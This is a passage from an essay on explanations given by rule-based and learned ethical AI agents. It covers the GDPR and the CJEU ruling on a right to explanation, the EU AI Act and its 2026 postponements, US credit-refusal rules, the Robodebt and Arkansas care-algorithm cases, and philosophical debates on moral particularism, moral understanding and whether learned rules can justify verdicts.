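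The court held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The description must also be concise and intelligible, so sending her only a formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. The court suggested that, for a credit profile like hers, it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

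This largely vindicates Selbst and Powles. The court gave a similar reason, that people cannot properly contest a decision if they don't know what led to it.

A rule-based agent is well placed to meet this standard. It can report the rule it applied, whereas a language model's written reasons may leave out what changed its answer. The shop agent's line about a missing certificate is also short and easy to understand, although the rule in ASP would probably count as a formula. The line also suggests which fact would have changed the verdict. But if the answer also broke a second rule, the agent would have to mention both rules.

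The ruling helps less with checking whether an explanation is true. The Austrian court's expert had wanted CK to receive a list of other scores, calculated the same way over about a year, so that she could compare them with hers. The CJEU held that if a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person affected may see. A company could not keep a learned rule from everyone by calling it a trade secret, but that person might have to rely on a judge to check it.

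The right to an explanation also does not oblige the company to show that its procedure is good. Dun & Bradstreet could explain accurately that it gave two factors equal weight without defending that choice. The GDPR deals with justification in other provisions. In the SCHUFA case, the CJEU pointed out that any use of personal data needs a lawful basis and that the organisation must be able to show that it complies with the regulation's principles. A national law that authorises automated decisions must also require appropriate statistical methods and measures to reduce errors.

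### Rules people wrote and rules a program learned

The GDPR covers automated decisions about people, however simple the program. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers only programs that count as AI systems, and whether a program counts depends partly on where its rules came from.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) list inductive logic programming among the techniques that make this possible. A program does not have to keep learning after its release to qualify. An agent that learned its rules with ILED or XHAIL would therefore probably count as an AI system even if its makers froze the rules before selling it.

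The guidelines also repeat the statement in the Act's preamble that the definition should not cover systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". Dyoub and colleagues wrote the certificate rule by hand before ILED learned an almost identical version. A system using the learned version probably meets the definition, but one using the hand-written version may not.

Even that is uncertain, because the guidelines also include expert systems, which draw conclusions from knowledge encoded by human experts. An answer set solver does much the same, so the owner of a hand-written agent could argue either way. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025) complained that an earlier version of the guidelines had made the preamble's contradictions about human-written rules worse. The July 2025 version still contains both passages, but it isn't binding, and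 only the CJEU can settle the question.

In 2026, EU lawmakers added a code for "symbolic AI and expert systems" to the list that certification bodies use. They evidently expect the Act to cover some such programs, but the code does not help decide which ones.

### The AI Act's duties and their dates

The Act's strictest duties concern high-risk systems. Many of these belong to the fields listed in its Annex III, which, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, include employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system its provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Four articles matter most for explanations:

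| Article | What it requires | Who mainly uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can automatically record events while it runs | Anyone investigating a failure |
| 13 | The deployer can interpret the system's output and gets instructions that cover its limitations | The deployer |
| 14 | People can oversee the system, override its output and stop it | The person in charge of oversight |
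| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected |

A rule-based agent could do well on the first three, because its log could store the facts, the rule and the derivation for every verdict, for an overseer to read. But the insulin experiment is a reason for caution about how much readable rules help an overseer.

Of the four articles, only Article 86, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, gives the affected person a right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of a system listed in Annex III, except critical infrastructure systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

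The right to explanation in Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide it. Before the Act was adopted, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on automated decisions, published an essay questioning how much the right would add if the GDPR already contained one. It does add coverage of decisions in which a human takes part. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 could also help someone whose employer dismissed her after reading an agent's verdict.

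How much detail she would get is still open. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must let people recognise a violation of their rights. It wants deployers to disclose the system's purpose, the specific data they used and how these led to the outcome. This is an advocate's reading of the law, but it fits the purpose the CJEU gave to explanations under the GDPR.

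In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 12, 13 and 14 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The articles had been due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Annex III fields and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems connected with certain regulated products.

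The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. According to the consolidated text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, so formally the right already applies. But the provisions that classify the Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that there is no high-risk system to explain before then, and the Omnibus does not resolve this.

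If a high-risk system reaches the market before the Act's requirements for it take effect, the Act will generally apply to its operators only once the system's design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. If an agent learns new rules from its conversations, it would be unclear how many new rules amount to a significant change in design.

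The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Lenders in the United States have had to explain credit refusals for decades. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days. The lender must either give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them. It isn't enough to say that she fell short of the lender's internal standards or required score.

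The lender must give its principal reasons, and they must accurately describe the factors it considered. This requires a faithful explanation, whether the lender used a written rule, a statistical model or an employee's judgment. Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting would probably fail this requirement because it does not identify any factor that counted against CK.

But under the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender need not describe how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It may write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short. She can check whether the lender has her address right, but she may not learn how long she needed to have lived there, or why moving recently should make it harder to borrow.

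### A suspended seller

No court or regulator appears to have assessed a rule-based ethical agent, so we have to work out how these duties would apply. Suppose Ana lives in Spain and earns her only income by selling hair-removal cream through a large online marketplace. She writes to a customer that the cream is "a healthy way to remove hair". The marketplace uses an agent that has learned the certificate rule. The agent finds no certificate and marks the message unethical, and the marketplace's software suspends her account.

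The GDPR probably covers this. The software made the decision without a human, it used data about Ana, and the loss of her income is a significant effect. The marketplace would need one of the three exceptions, perhaps by arguing that its contract with her makes automatic suspension necessary. It would then have to let her contest the decision before a human, and she could demand an explanation.

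Small changes to the story would remove some of these rights:

- If Ana traded through a limited company, the company could not use Articles 15 and 22, because they protect only human beings.
- If an employee seriously reviewed every flag before suspending anyone, the decision would not be solely automated. If the employee simply confirmed almost every flag, the SCHUFA ruling suggests that the agent's verdict could itself count as the decision.
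- If the agent only displayed a warning, the effect on Ana would probably be too small.

Article 86 of the AI Act would not cover her, because running an online marketplace is not one of the Annex III fields. It might cover an employee of the marketplace, because Annex III includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour, and Dyoub and colleagues designed their agent partly to check whether customer-service staff follow a code of conduct. The American duty would apply only if a lender had refused or withdrawn credit.

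Another European law, the Digital Services Act, may fit Ana's situation better than any of these. It requires companies that host users' content to give a clear statement of reasons when they suspend an account for breaking the law or the company's terms. The statement must cover the facts, any use of automation, and the legal or contractual ground. Larger platforms must also handle complaints for free and may not let software alone decide them. These duties cover public listings, but it is less clear whether they cover a private message to a customer.

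If the marketplace disclosed everything the agent had, Ana would receive three things:

| Material | What she would learn |
|---|---|
| The learned rule | Answers that make a claim need a verified certificate |
| The derivation | The agent treated her sentence as a claim and had no certificate on record |
| The training cases | The rule came from five verdicts on slimming and hair-removal products |

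This would give Ana a good argument. The trainer accepted the fifth answer, which used much the same words without a certificate, so she could ask why those words counted as a claim when she used them. She would not have found this inconsistency from the printed reason alone.

Even so, winning the argument would not restore her account. For that, she would need four things from outside the program:

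- A legal basis. "Unethical" is not a legal category. The marketplace has to identify a law or a term of its contract that Ana broke, and it needs a lawful ground for letting software decide.
- A check of the facts. Somebody has to find out whether a certificate exists and whether her sentence really is a health claim.
- A responsible person. An employee in customer support might have the power to restore the account but not to change the rule. Ana needs the first power, and the next seller needs someone with the second.
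- An appeal. Ana has to be able to reach those people in time to save her business, and to go to a court or another independent body if they refuse. A successful appeal should also lead the marketplace to review other suspensions under the same rule.

### Robodebt: a simple rule with no legal basis

Governments have much more experience than ethicists of applying explicit rules to people. One of the systems described below calculated debts and the other calculated hours of care, so neither was an ethical agent. But both show what can happen to people when an organisation relies on a rule that someone could, in principle, read and check.

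Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme called Robodebt to recover welfare payments. A person's entitlement depended on her income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only a total for a longer period. The scheme spread that total evenly across the fortnights and compared the average with the income she had reported. If the average was higher and she could not explain the difference, the scheme could treat the average as her real income and calculate a debt.

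Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. She correctly reported no income while claiming. Averaging would divide A$26,000 by 26 and assign her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. The government could show her every step of the correct arithmetic, but the resulting debt would be false. To disprove it, she might have to find payslips several years old.

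This flaw is easy to see once the rule is stated, and people pointed it out. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, held in 2017 that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal his decisions, but it kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about them.

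A Federal Court case that Victoria Legal Aid brought for Deanna Amato led to the correction. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no proper basis, and that month it stopped relying on averages alone. In 2020 it announced refunds of about A$721 million. A class action for other recipients led to a settlement.

In 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that this use of averaging did not fit the legislation, so some officials knew of a legal objection to the rule before the scheme began. Clearer letters would have helped people challenge their debts sooner, but the main failure was that those with the power to stop the scheme did not stop it.

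Under the EU's AI Act, a program like Robodebt might not count as an AI system, because people wrote its rule. The GDPR would be more useful to someone subject to such a program, since it covers automated decisions whether or not they involve AI.

### Arkansas: a rule that nobody had properly adopted

Until 2016, nurses in the US state of Arkansas assessed disabled people with low incomes and used their own judgment to set each person's hours of home care. That year, the state switched to an algorithm that placed each person in a group based on answers to a questionnaire, and the group determined the hours.

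Many people lost care that they depended on to eat, wash and get out of bed. Colin Lecher's article for The Verge, *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (2018), describes one of them, Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. The algorithm cut her care from 56 hours a week to 32.

A derivation could have shown Dobbs which group she was in and which answers had put her there, but not that the software contained mistakes. Lecher reports that litigation revealed the program did not properly account for diabetes or cerebral palsy. The cerebral palsy error affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours. A faithful explanation would have accurately described the faulty calculation, so finding the mistakes required someone to compare the program with the method it was supposed to follow.

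Legal Aid of Arkansas represented several recipients, including Bradley Ledgerwood. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the state from applying the algorithm to them. The court found that they were likely to prove that the state had not given the public proper notice of the new method. In 2018, a trial judge struck the rule down for that reason.

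State law required the department to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before adopting it. Because of this requirement, the recipients could stop the cuts without the court having to decide whether 32 hours was enough for someone like Dobbs. If the department had clearly described the algorithm beforehand, disabled people and their carers could also have asked how it treated cerebral palsy before anyone lost care.

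Private companies usually have no such duty to consult the public about their rules. Ana's marketplace could adopt the certificate rule without asking any sellers. Amato and Ledgerwood both had legal aid, but a seller with a small income might not find a lawyer willing to challenge the rule.

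## Philosophical arguments: stating a reason and understanding it

The lawyers in the Robodebt and Arkansas cases objected to particular rules. Some philosophers raise more general objections, which would apply even to a lawful rule that ethicists had approved. Some think moral judgment does not consist of rules, so no list of rules can capture it. Others accept that a program might contain a good rule but deny that it could understand the reasons for the rule or act on them. Both objections cast doubt on whether a printed reason can justify anything.

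### Features that change sides

Jonathan Dancy is the best-known defender of moral particularism, the view that moral judgment does not depend on general principles. He starts from holism about reasons, the claim that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. For example, having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to return it to her, but it is no reason if you discover that she stole the book from a library.

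The Andersons' first program, Jeremy, added up everyone's pleasure regardless of its source. It would have counted a bully's enjoyment in humiliating someone in favour of the humiliation, although most people think the enjoyment makes it worse.

Dancy believes that we cannot codify the step from facts to reasons or the step from reasons to an overall verdict. GenEth codifies both. In its driving principle, respect for the driver's autonomy always counts in favour of leaving him in charge, and the clauses determine when something else matters more. If a driver aimed his car at a pedestrian, GenEth would treat his autonomy as a reason to let him continue, though other duties could override it. A particularist could reply that in this case his autonomy is no reason at all to let him continue.

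Dancy also distinguishes a reason from a condition that merely allows something else to be a reason. The shop's certificate rule has three conditions: the message is an answer, it makes a claim, and the customer has no evidence for the claim. Only the third is an objection, since there is nothing wrong with a message being an answer and shops are entitled to make claims. A person explaining the verdict would emphasise the third condition, but the derivation lists all three in the same way and shows only that the verdict needed them all.

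### Competence without a code

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that nobody can write down a good person's moral outlook as a code. Someone who applied even a very careful code mechanically would sooner or later reach a verdict that its author thought wrong. The author need not have changed her mind, because no formula could have fully expressed her view in the first place.

McDowell thinks we have no good reason to assume that someone who judges new moral cases consistently must be following a rule, even one she cannot state. Arithmetic itself depends on people sharing a sense of what it means to go on "in the same way." McDowell uses Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who has to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and insists that he is going on in the same way. Repeating the formula won't help, because he is already applying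 it as he understands it.

A computer will not surprise us as the pupil did, because its circuits determine what it does with each symbol. But somebody still has to decide whether "You'll feel lighter within a week" is a claim. A further rule might define a claim as a factual statement about what a product does, but then somebody would have to decide whether the sentence is factual. Eventually a person, or a program that has learned from people's examples, has to apply a word without relying on another definition.

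Defenders of principles accept part of this. John Stuart Mill thought that nobody could write rules of conduct that needed no exceptions, and Ross thought that people had to study each situation before deciding which duty was weightier. McDowell was also writing about a whole conception of how to live, which is much harder to codify than honesty in selling slimming products. His argument gives good reason to expect exceptions to the certificate rule, but it does not show that the rule is bad for the cases it was meant for.

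### Rules that allow for context

Dancy argues from holism that morality does not need principles. John Horty's *Reasons as Defaults* (2012) challenges that inference, because general rules can themselves make a feature's force depend on context.

Horty uses Raymond Reiter's default logic and writes a default rule as X → Y. If X holds, the default is triggered and X is a reason for Y, unless another rule excludes the default. A stronger default that supports the opposite conclusion can still defeat a triggered one.

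We can write Ross's broken promise and the stolen book as five rules:

```
d1: promised          → meet your friend
d2: accident          → help the victims
    (d2 is stronger than d1, and you cannot do both)

d3: borrowed          → return the book to the lender
d4: the lender stole it → exclude d3
d5: the lender stole it → return the book to the library
```

If you come across an accident on the way to meet your friend, both d1 and d2 are triggered, and d2 defeats d1. Your promise is still a reason to meet her, which is why you owe her an apology. In the stolen book case, d4 excludes d3, so you owe the thief nothing for having borrowed it. Borrowing is a reason in ordinary cases but not in this one, as Dancy says, but both results follow from general rules.

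The usual way to write these exceptions in ASP loses the difference:

```
meet ← promised, not accident.
returnToLender ← borrowed, not stolen.
```

The two rules have the same form, so a derivation would show only that an exception applied. A programmer could write a longer program that recorded whether a reason was outweighed or no longer applied. A learner like ILED would have trouble learning the difference, because the trainer's verdict is the same in both cases. It would need examples of what people owe one another afterwards, such as apologies.

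*The Logic of Reasons* (Nair and Horty, 2014) treats the accumulation of reasons as a topic of its own. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but together they may not be, because rain on a hot day can make a run more pleasant. A system of defaults can handle this, but somebody has to add a rule for the combination.

Horty's reply is convincing against the inference from holism to particularism, but less effective against McDowell, because it doesn't show that anyone could finish the list of rules. If the programmer forgot d4 and d5, the program would advise you to return the book to the thief, and its explanation would still be faithful.

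Critics also object that particularism flattens the moral landscape. If any feature can be a reason in a suitable context, cruelty seems no more important than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Some particularists answer that cruelty is a default reason, which counts unless something prevents it, while shoelaces matter only in unusual circumstances. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most versions of this distinction are implausible or fail to solve the problem. Vayrynen (2004), in *Particularism and Default Reasons*, adds that default reasons do not support particularism over its rivals.

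Accepting particularism would change how someone audits a learned rule. If an ethicist gave GenEth a duty that depended on a car's colour, an auditor would reject it at once, because she knows that the colour almost never matters morally. A strict particularist would have to examine each case before agreeing with her.

### Learning cases and revising them

Dancy had suggested that neural networks might help explain how people could learn to judge cases without principles. Marcello Guarini explored the idea in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006), where he trained a network on examples of killing and letting die. As Anderson and Anderson describe it, the network classified actions as acceptable or unacceptable depending on their motives and consequences.

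Guarini concluded that some classification may be possible without consulting explicit principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify cases. Suppose you have approved of one killing and condemned a similar one. To decide whether to change either verdict, you have to find a difference between the cases and ask whether it matters. If you decide that self-defence is the difference that matters, you have made a claim that applies to other killings too.

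A small network trained on one subject is little evidence about moral competence in general, and it may have learned a regularity that nobody wrote down. The point about revision is more persuasive. People usually dispute a verdict by comparing cases. When the suspended seller Ana points out that the trainer accepted words like hers, she assumes that similar messages deserve similar treatment. She needs principles for this, but they can be provisional and incomplete.

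### What understanding adds

A program may have a good rule without understanding why the rule is good. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills distinguishes knowing that an act is wrong from understanding why it is wrong. In one of her examples, a woman accepts from a trustworthy friend that eating meat is wrong and thinks no further about it. She may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she could not work out whether wearing leather is wrong too.

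As Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, points out, most recent work treats moral understanding, as Hills does, as understanding *why* something is so. For Hills this involves six abilities, which people can have to different degrees. The table applies them to the shop agent and GenEth:

| Ability | Shop agent | GenEth |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation of the verdict | No. People can enter facts, verdicts and rules, but not the reason for a rule. | Partly. An ethicist can enter a feature that explains why two cases differ. |
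| Explain the verdict in one's own words | No. It fills in stored phrases. | Partly. It puts the clause into plain language but cannot rephrase it for someone who is puzzled. |
| Draw the verdict from the reasons | Yes | Yes |
| Draw a similar verdict from similar reasons | Partly. It applies its rule to new answers, including the perfume advertisement. | Partly. It judges new cases provisionally but produces a tie over the pedestrian. |
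| Give the right reason when told the verdict | Partly. After one case, its reason was that the text was an answer. | Partly. Its reason in the hospital case changed as it learned more cases. |
| Give the right reason for a similar verdict | Only if someone has already listed the relevant condition | Partly. It can detect that a feature is missing, but a person has to name the feature. |

Both programs do best at drawing a verdict from reasons, which is what logic programs are designed to do. They do worst when a case requires recognising a consideration that is not yet in the program. A language model would be much better at following and giving explanations, but it might do badly on the fourth ability. For example, GPT-5.2 violated a principle it had stated when the researchers swapped the men and the women.

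Hills thinks understanding matters partly because it belongs to good character. Her *Moral Testimony* (2013) discusses the view that we should try to gain and use moral understanding instead of trusting what others tell us. Maria Altepeter, in *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, quotes Hills's distinction between being one's own moral compass and merely "having access to a moral compass". An employee who drops a claim only because the agent flags it merely has access to a compass. If the agent approves a sales pitch that terrifies a customer with true statistics, the employee may not notice anything wrong.

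A program could be more useful to her if it helped her think. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes testimony we simply defer to from testimony we use cooperatively, and argues that the cooperative kind can pass on understanding. Showing the employee only the verdict "unethical" encourages her to defer to it. If she also saw the training cases, she could work out what the unacceptable answers have in common and ask whether perfume is different. An experiment would be needed to find out whether employees would do this.

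### Understanding as moral knowledge

In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), Paulina Sliwa argues that moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong. Hills, by contrast, separates moral understanding from moral knowledge, partly because people can gain moral knowledge from someone else without gaining any understanding. Sliwa can accept that such a person understands little, since being told one answer doesn't give them much ability to find others.

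Sliwa thinks Hills's account is too narrow, and she puts less weight on fluent explanation. Someone may reliably see when a joke has become cruel but be unable to say much about why. On Hills's account, this person lacks part of what understanding requires, but on Sliwa's, they could understand cruelty very well. The shop agent, by contrast, can always print a reason, but after its first training case it would have classified a greeting as unethical.

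If Sliwa is right, a printed reason is weak evidence of understanding, and we should look at how well the agent tells right from wrong across many cases. That is hard to judge without an independent standard. The Andersons' Ethical Turing Test was a start, but even a perfect score would not settle whether a program can know anything, since philosophers usually take knowledge to require belief.

Sliwa also objects that Hills cannot explain why first-personal experience matters. Tammy Dobbs, who lost hours of home care in Arkansas, probably understood what was wrong with the cut better than someone who had only read the rule. The programs have no such experience, and neither do many of the experts who label their cases. This is a good argument for having people who receive care help judge a care robot's training cases, in addition to the argument that they deserve a say.

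### Acting for moral reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made a stronger claim about machines in a 2015 paper on autonomous weapons. According to *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), a blog post about the paper, they thought that existing objections tended to depend on shortcomings that better technology might remove. They wanted an objection that applied even to a weapon that chose its targets as well as a human soldier.

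Some philosophers argue that moral judgment cannot be reduced to rules, so a robot could not replicate it. They also argue that even if a robot could always choose the right action, it could not act for a reason. To do that, in their view, an agent has to take some consideration as a reason, which requires attitudes such as beliefs or desires. They think machines have no such attitudes, so a robot that spared a civilian would do the right thing but not for the right reason.

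To show why this matters, they imagine a racist soldier who obeys the laws of war but is glad of the chance to kill members of a group he hates. Most of us would be disturbed by a policy of recruiting such people, even if the recruits shot only legitimate targets. They also discuss a sociopathic soldier who is unmoved by moral reasons, and they think an autonomous weapon resembles him. They do not rule out using such weapons, because the objection could be outweighed if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

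The comparison with the sociopath is less persuasive than it first seems. We may be uneasy about him because we suspect he will eventually shoot someone he shouldn't, and this suspicion is hard to set aside when we imagine the case. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* also disputes the argument that autonomous weapons are impermissible in principle. Even if Purves and his co-authors are right, their argument is about what is missing when a machine acts. The racist soldier's motive does not make a legitimate target illegitimate, so a commander could still justify the choice of target.

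Robert Sparrow's *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021) challenges printed justifications more directly. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that an ethical dilemma is a problem for a particular person, not just for anyone in similar circumstances. He also argues that the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life of the person making it. Advice about caring for a dying parent means more from someone who has done it. A machine has no life that could give its words this authority.

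This seems right about many personal decisions, and a care home should take it seriously before letting a robot tell a resident what he owes his family. It is less convincing about public standards. A regulator can explain why health claims need evidence without having bought a useless slimming product herself, and most people would want her reasons to be just as good if someone else gave them.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen answer such doubts in *Moral Machines* (2009) by asking what a machine can do. They distinguish operational morality, where designers have settled the ethical questions in advance, from functional morality, where a machine can itself assess and respond to some ethical challenges. How much functional morality a machine has depends on its autonomy and its sensitivity to values. They do not claim that such a machine would be a full moral agent. They suggest that consciousness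 and understanding evolved in humans as ways of meeting certain challenges, and that there may be other ways to meet them.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* extends this approach to blame. A useful military robot would have to distinguish combatants from civilians, and since it would sometimes get this wrong, it would also have to respond appropriately when people blamed it. This is a helpful test because we can observe the response. The agents in this field would mostly fail it. If Ana told the shop agent that its verdict was unfair, the agent couldn't use her complaint until somebody turned it into a labelled case. So the functional reply doesn't defend present machines, though it may defend some future one.

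### Citing a rule that understands nothing

The shop agent's reasons could justify its verdicts even if the agent understands nothing. Denying this requires the premise that a reason justifies a verdict only if whatever produced the reason understands it, and statutes are a counterexample. A statute understands nothing, yet a judge can cite it for her decision and a citizen can defend it to a neighbour. Whether a reason justifies a verdict depends on whether the reason is good and whether somebody can defend it.

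This reply defends the printed reason, but it requires people who rely on a program's rule to know what the rule is for and to notice when a case falls outside its purpose. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park, and his critic Lon Fuller asked whether it would stop veterans from mounting a working army truck there as a war memorial. A judge can see that the rule was probably meant to keep the park quiet and safe, and that a truck on a pedestal threatens neither aim. A program that found "vehicle" and "in the park" among its facts would report a violation.

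Whoever defends the verdict needs the abilities on Hills's list. If Ana asks why her sentence needed a certificate, an employee who repeats "no verified certificate" has told her only what the program checked. He is in much the same position as the woman who took her friend's word about meat. To justify the verdict, he has to explain why buyers need evidence, listen to why Ana thinks her case is different, and be able to tell whether she is right. He also needs permission to act on his conclusion, or at least access to someone who has it.

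People may have a reason to obey a statute even when they disagree with it, because a legislature has debated and adopted it. They have no such reason to obey the agent's rule just because ILED found that it was short and fit five examples. If a company wants to rely on such a rule, its managers have to adopt it and defend it as they would any other company policy, and they can't do that by saying that the system learned it.

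Judges also apply a statute one case at a time, while a program could apply its rule to thousands of chats before anyone reviewed its verdicts. If someone had to think through every verdict, a company would have little use for the program. It would be reasonable to require that someone understand the rule before its release, check a sample of verdicts (including approvals) and be available when a person objects. People would still do most of the justifying, but they would not have to do it separately for every verdict.

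### Why learn the rules at all?

Scott Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, presents a catch-22: if people have to recognise good reasons anyway, they might as well write the rules. Suppose a learning program rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant is short and lives in a neighbourhood where most people have dark skin. We can dismiss this explanation only because we already know that these considerations are unacceptable. But if we know which considerations are acceptable, such as the applicant's debts and savings, Robbins thinks we can put them into an ordinary program without machine learning. If we don't know, the explanation won't help us judge the decision. For example, a program might explain every brushstroke in a modern painting, but without an agreed list of good reasons for brushstrokes, nobody could use the explanations to reject any of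 them.

Robbins argues against opaque systems and recommends old-fashioned explicit rules for decisions that require an explanation. His later paper, *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (2025), criticises only post-hoc explanations and advises against black-box models wherever people need to interpret the result. His dilemma still applies to *learning* readable rules, and it readily applies to the shop demonstration because its designers already had the rule.

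One way to escape the dilemma is to rely on a track record instead of reasons. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Stefan Buijsman, 2023) discusses Alex London's argument that medicine often does this. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. Buijsman objects that the doctors could still explain their decision to prescribe it, because they had seen it work. Ethical verdicts raise a further problem, because judging an action unethical is much more like judging who is the best candidate for a job than like judging whether a mole is cancerous. Robbins's later paper distinguishes the last two cases. If a program classifies a mole as cancerous, a biopsy can check the result, but no such test can establish that an applicant was the best candidate. People disagree about the criteria for the best candidate, so they have to evaluate the criteria themselves.

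Buijsman's own answer to Robbins is better, namely that people can often judge whether a decision rests on good reasons without being able to write a rule for making it. We can tell that someone drives well, and criticise her for braking too late, but few of us could write a program that drives. McDowell's argument suggests that moral competence is similar. A trainer might see immediately that the perfume advertisement is harmless but need much longer to state an exception that covers it.

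This defence raises a problem for builders of learned rules. If ethical judgment is easy to codify, people can write the rules themselves. If it is very hard to codify, people need examples to convey what they know, but a short rule learned from those examples will probably leave much of it out. The argument for learning rules is strongest between these extremes, where people agree about cases and have not yet found the rule, but could recognise it as a good rule if they saw it.

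MedEthEx's designers, for example, knew that harm, benefit and autonomy mattered, but not how they combined. Suppose we require only that more harm, more lost benefit or less autonomy never weakens the case for challenging a refusal. There are still 175 ways to assign "accept" or "challenge" to the 18 possible cases, including always challenging and never challenging. The calculation behind this count does not appear in the Andersons' papers.

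The four training verdicts rule out nearly all of these. On a natural scoring of the cases, the antibiotic patient risks severe harm and loses a great deal of benefit, and the cancer patient risks some harm and loses some benefit. The other two risk no harm, but the virus patient loses some benefit and the patient with the facial growth loses a great deal. Only three policies fit all four verdicts. They differ over patients who refuse without full autonomy and risk harm but lose no benefit, such as a drunk man who refuses a tetanus jab after cutting his hand. MedEthEx learned to challenge every such refusal. The other two policies are to challenge it only if the harm could be severe, and to always accept it.

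A list of acceptable considerations would have left the designers with 175 policies, whereas four agreed verdicts left them with one question to ask an ethicist. Robbins could reply that an ethics panel might label all 18 cases in an afternoon without needing the learner, and for this dilemma he would be right. But the driving example had thousands of combinations, and no panel would work through them all. In that example, a program that proposes a rule and finds the cases where competing rules give different verdicts could save people a lot of work and show them questions they had overlooked.

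Robbins comes close to accepting this use. He imagines a diagnostic program that relies on the exact colour of a patient's eyes. Researchers could test whether eye colour indicates the disease and, if it does, add it to an ordinary program. Builders of ethical agents can similarly treat a learned rule as a proposal for people to examine and then adopt, amend or reject. Since no experiment can confirm a moral rule, people have to examine it through arguments and further cases, with help from those whom the rule will affect.

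That answer does not work for an agent that uses each new rule immediately, as the chat monitor does. Unless somebody reads the rule first, the next employee may receive a verdict based on a reason that no person has considered.
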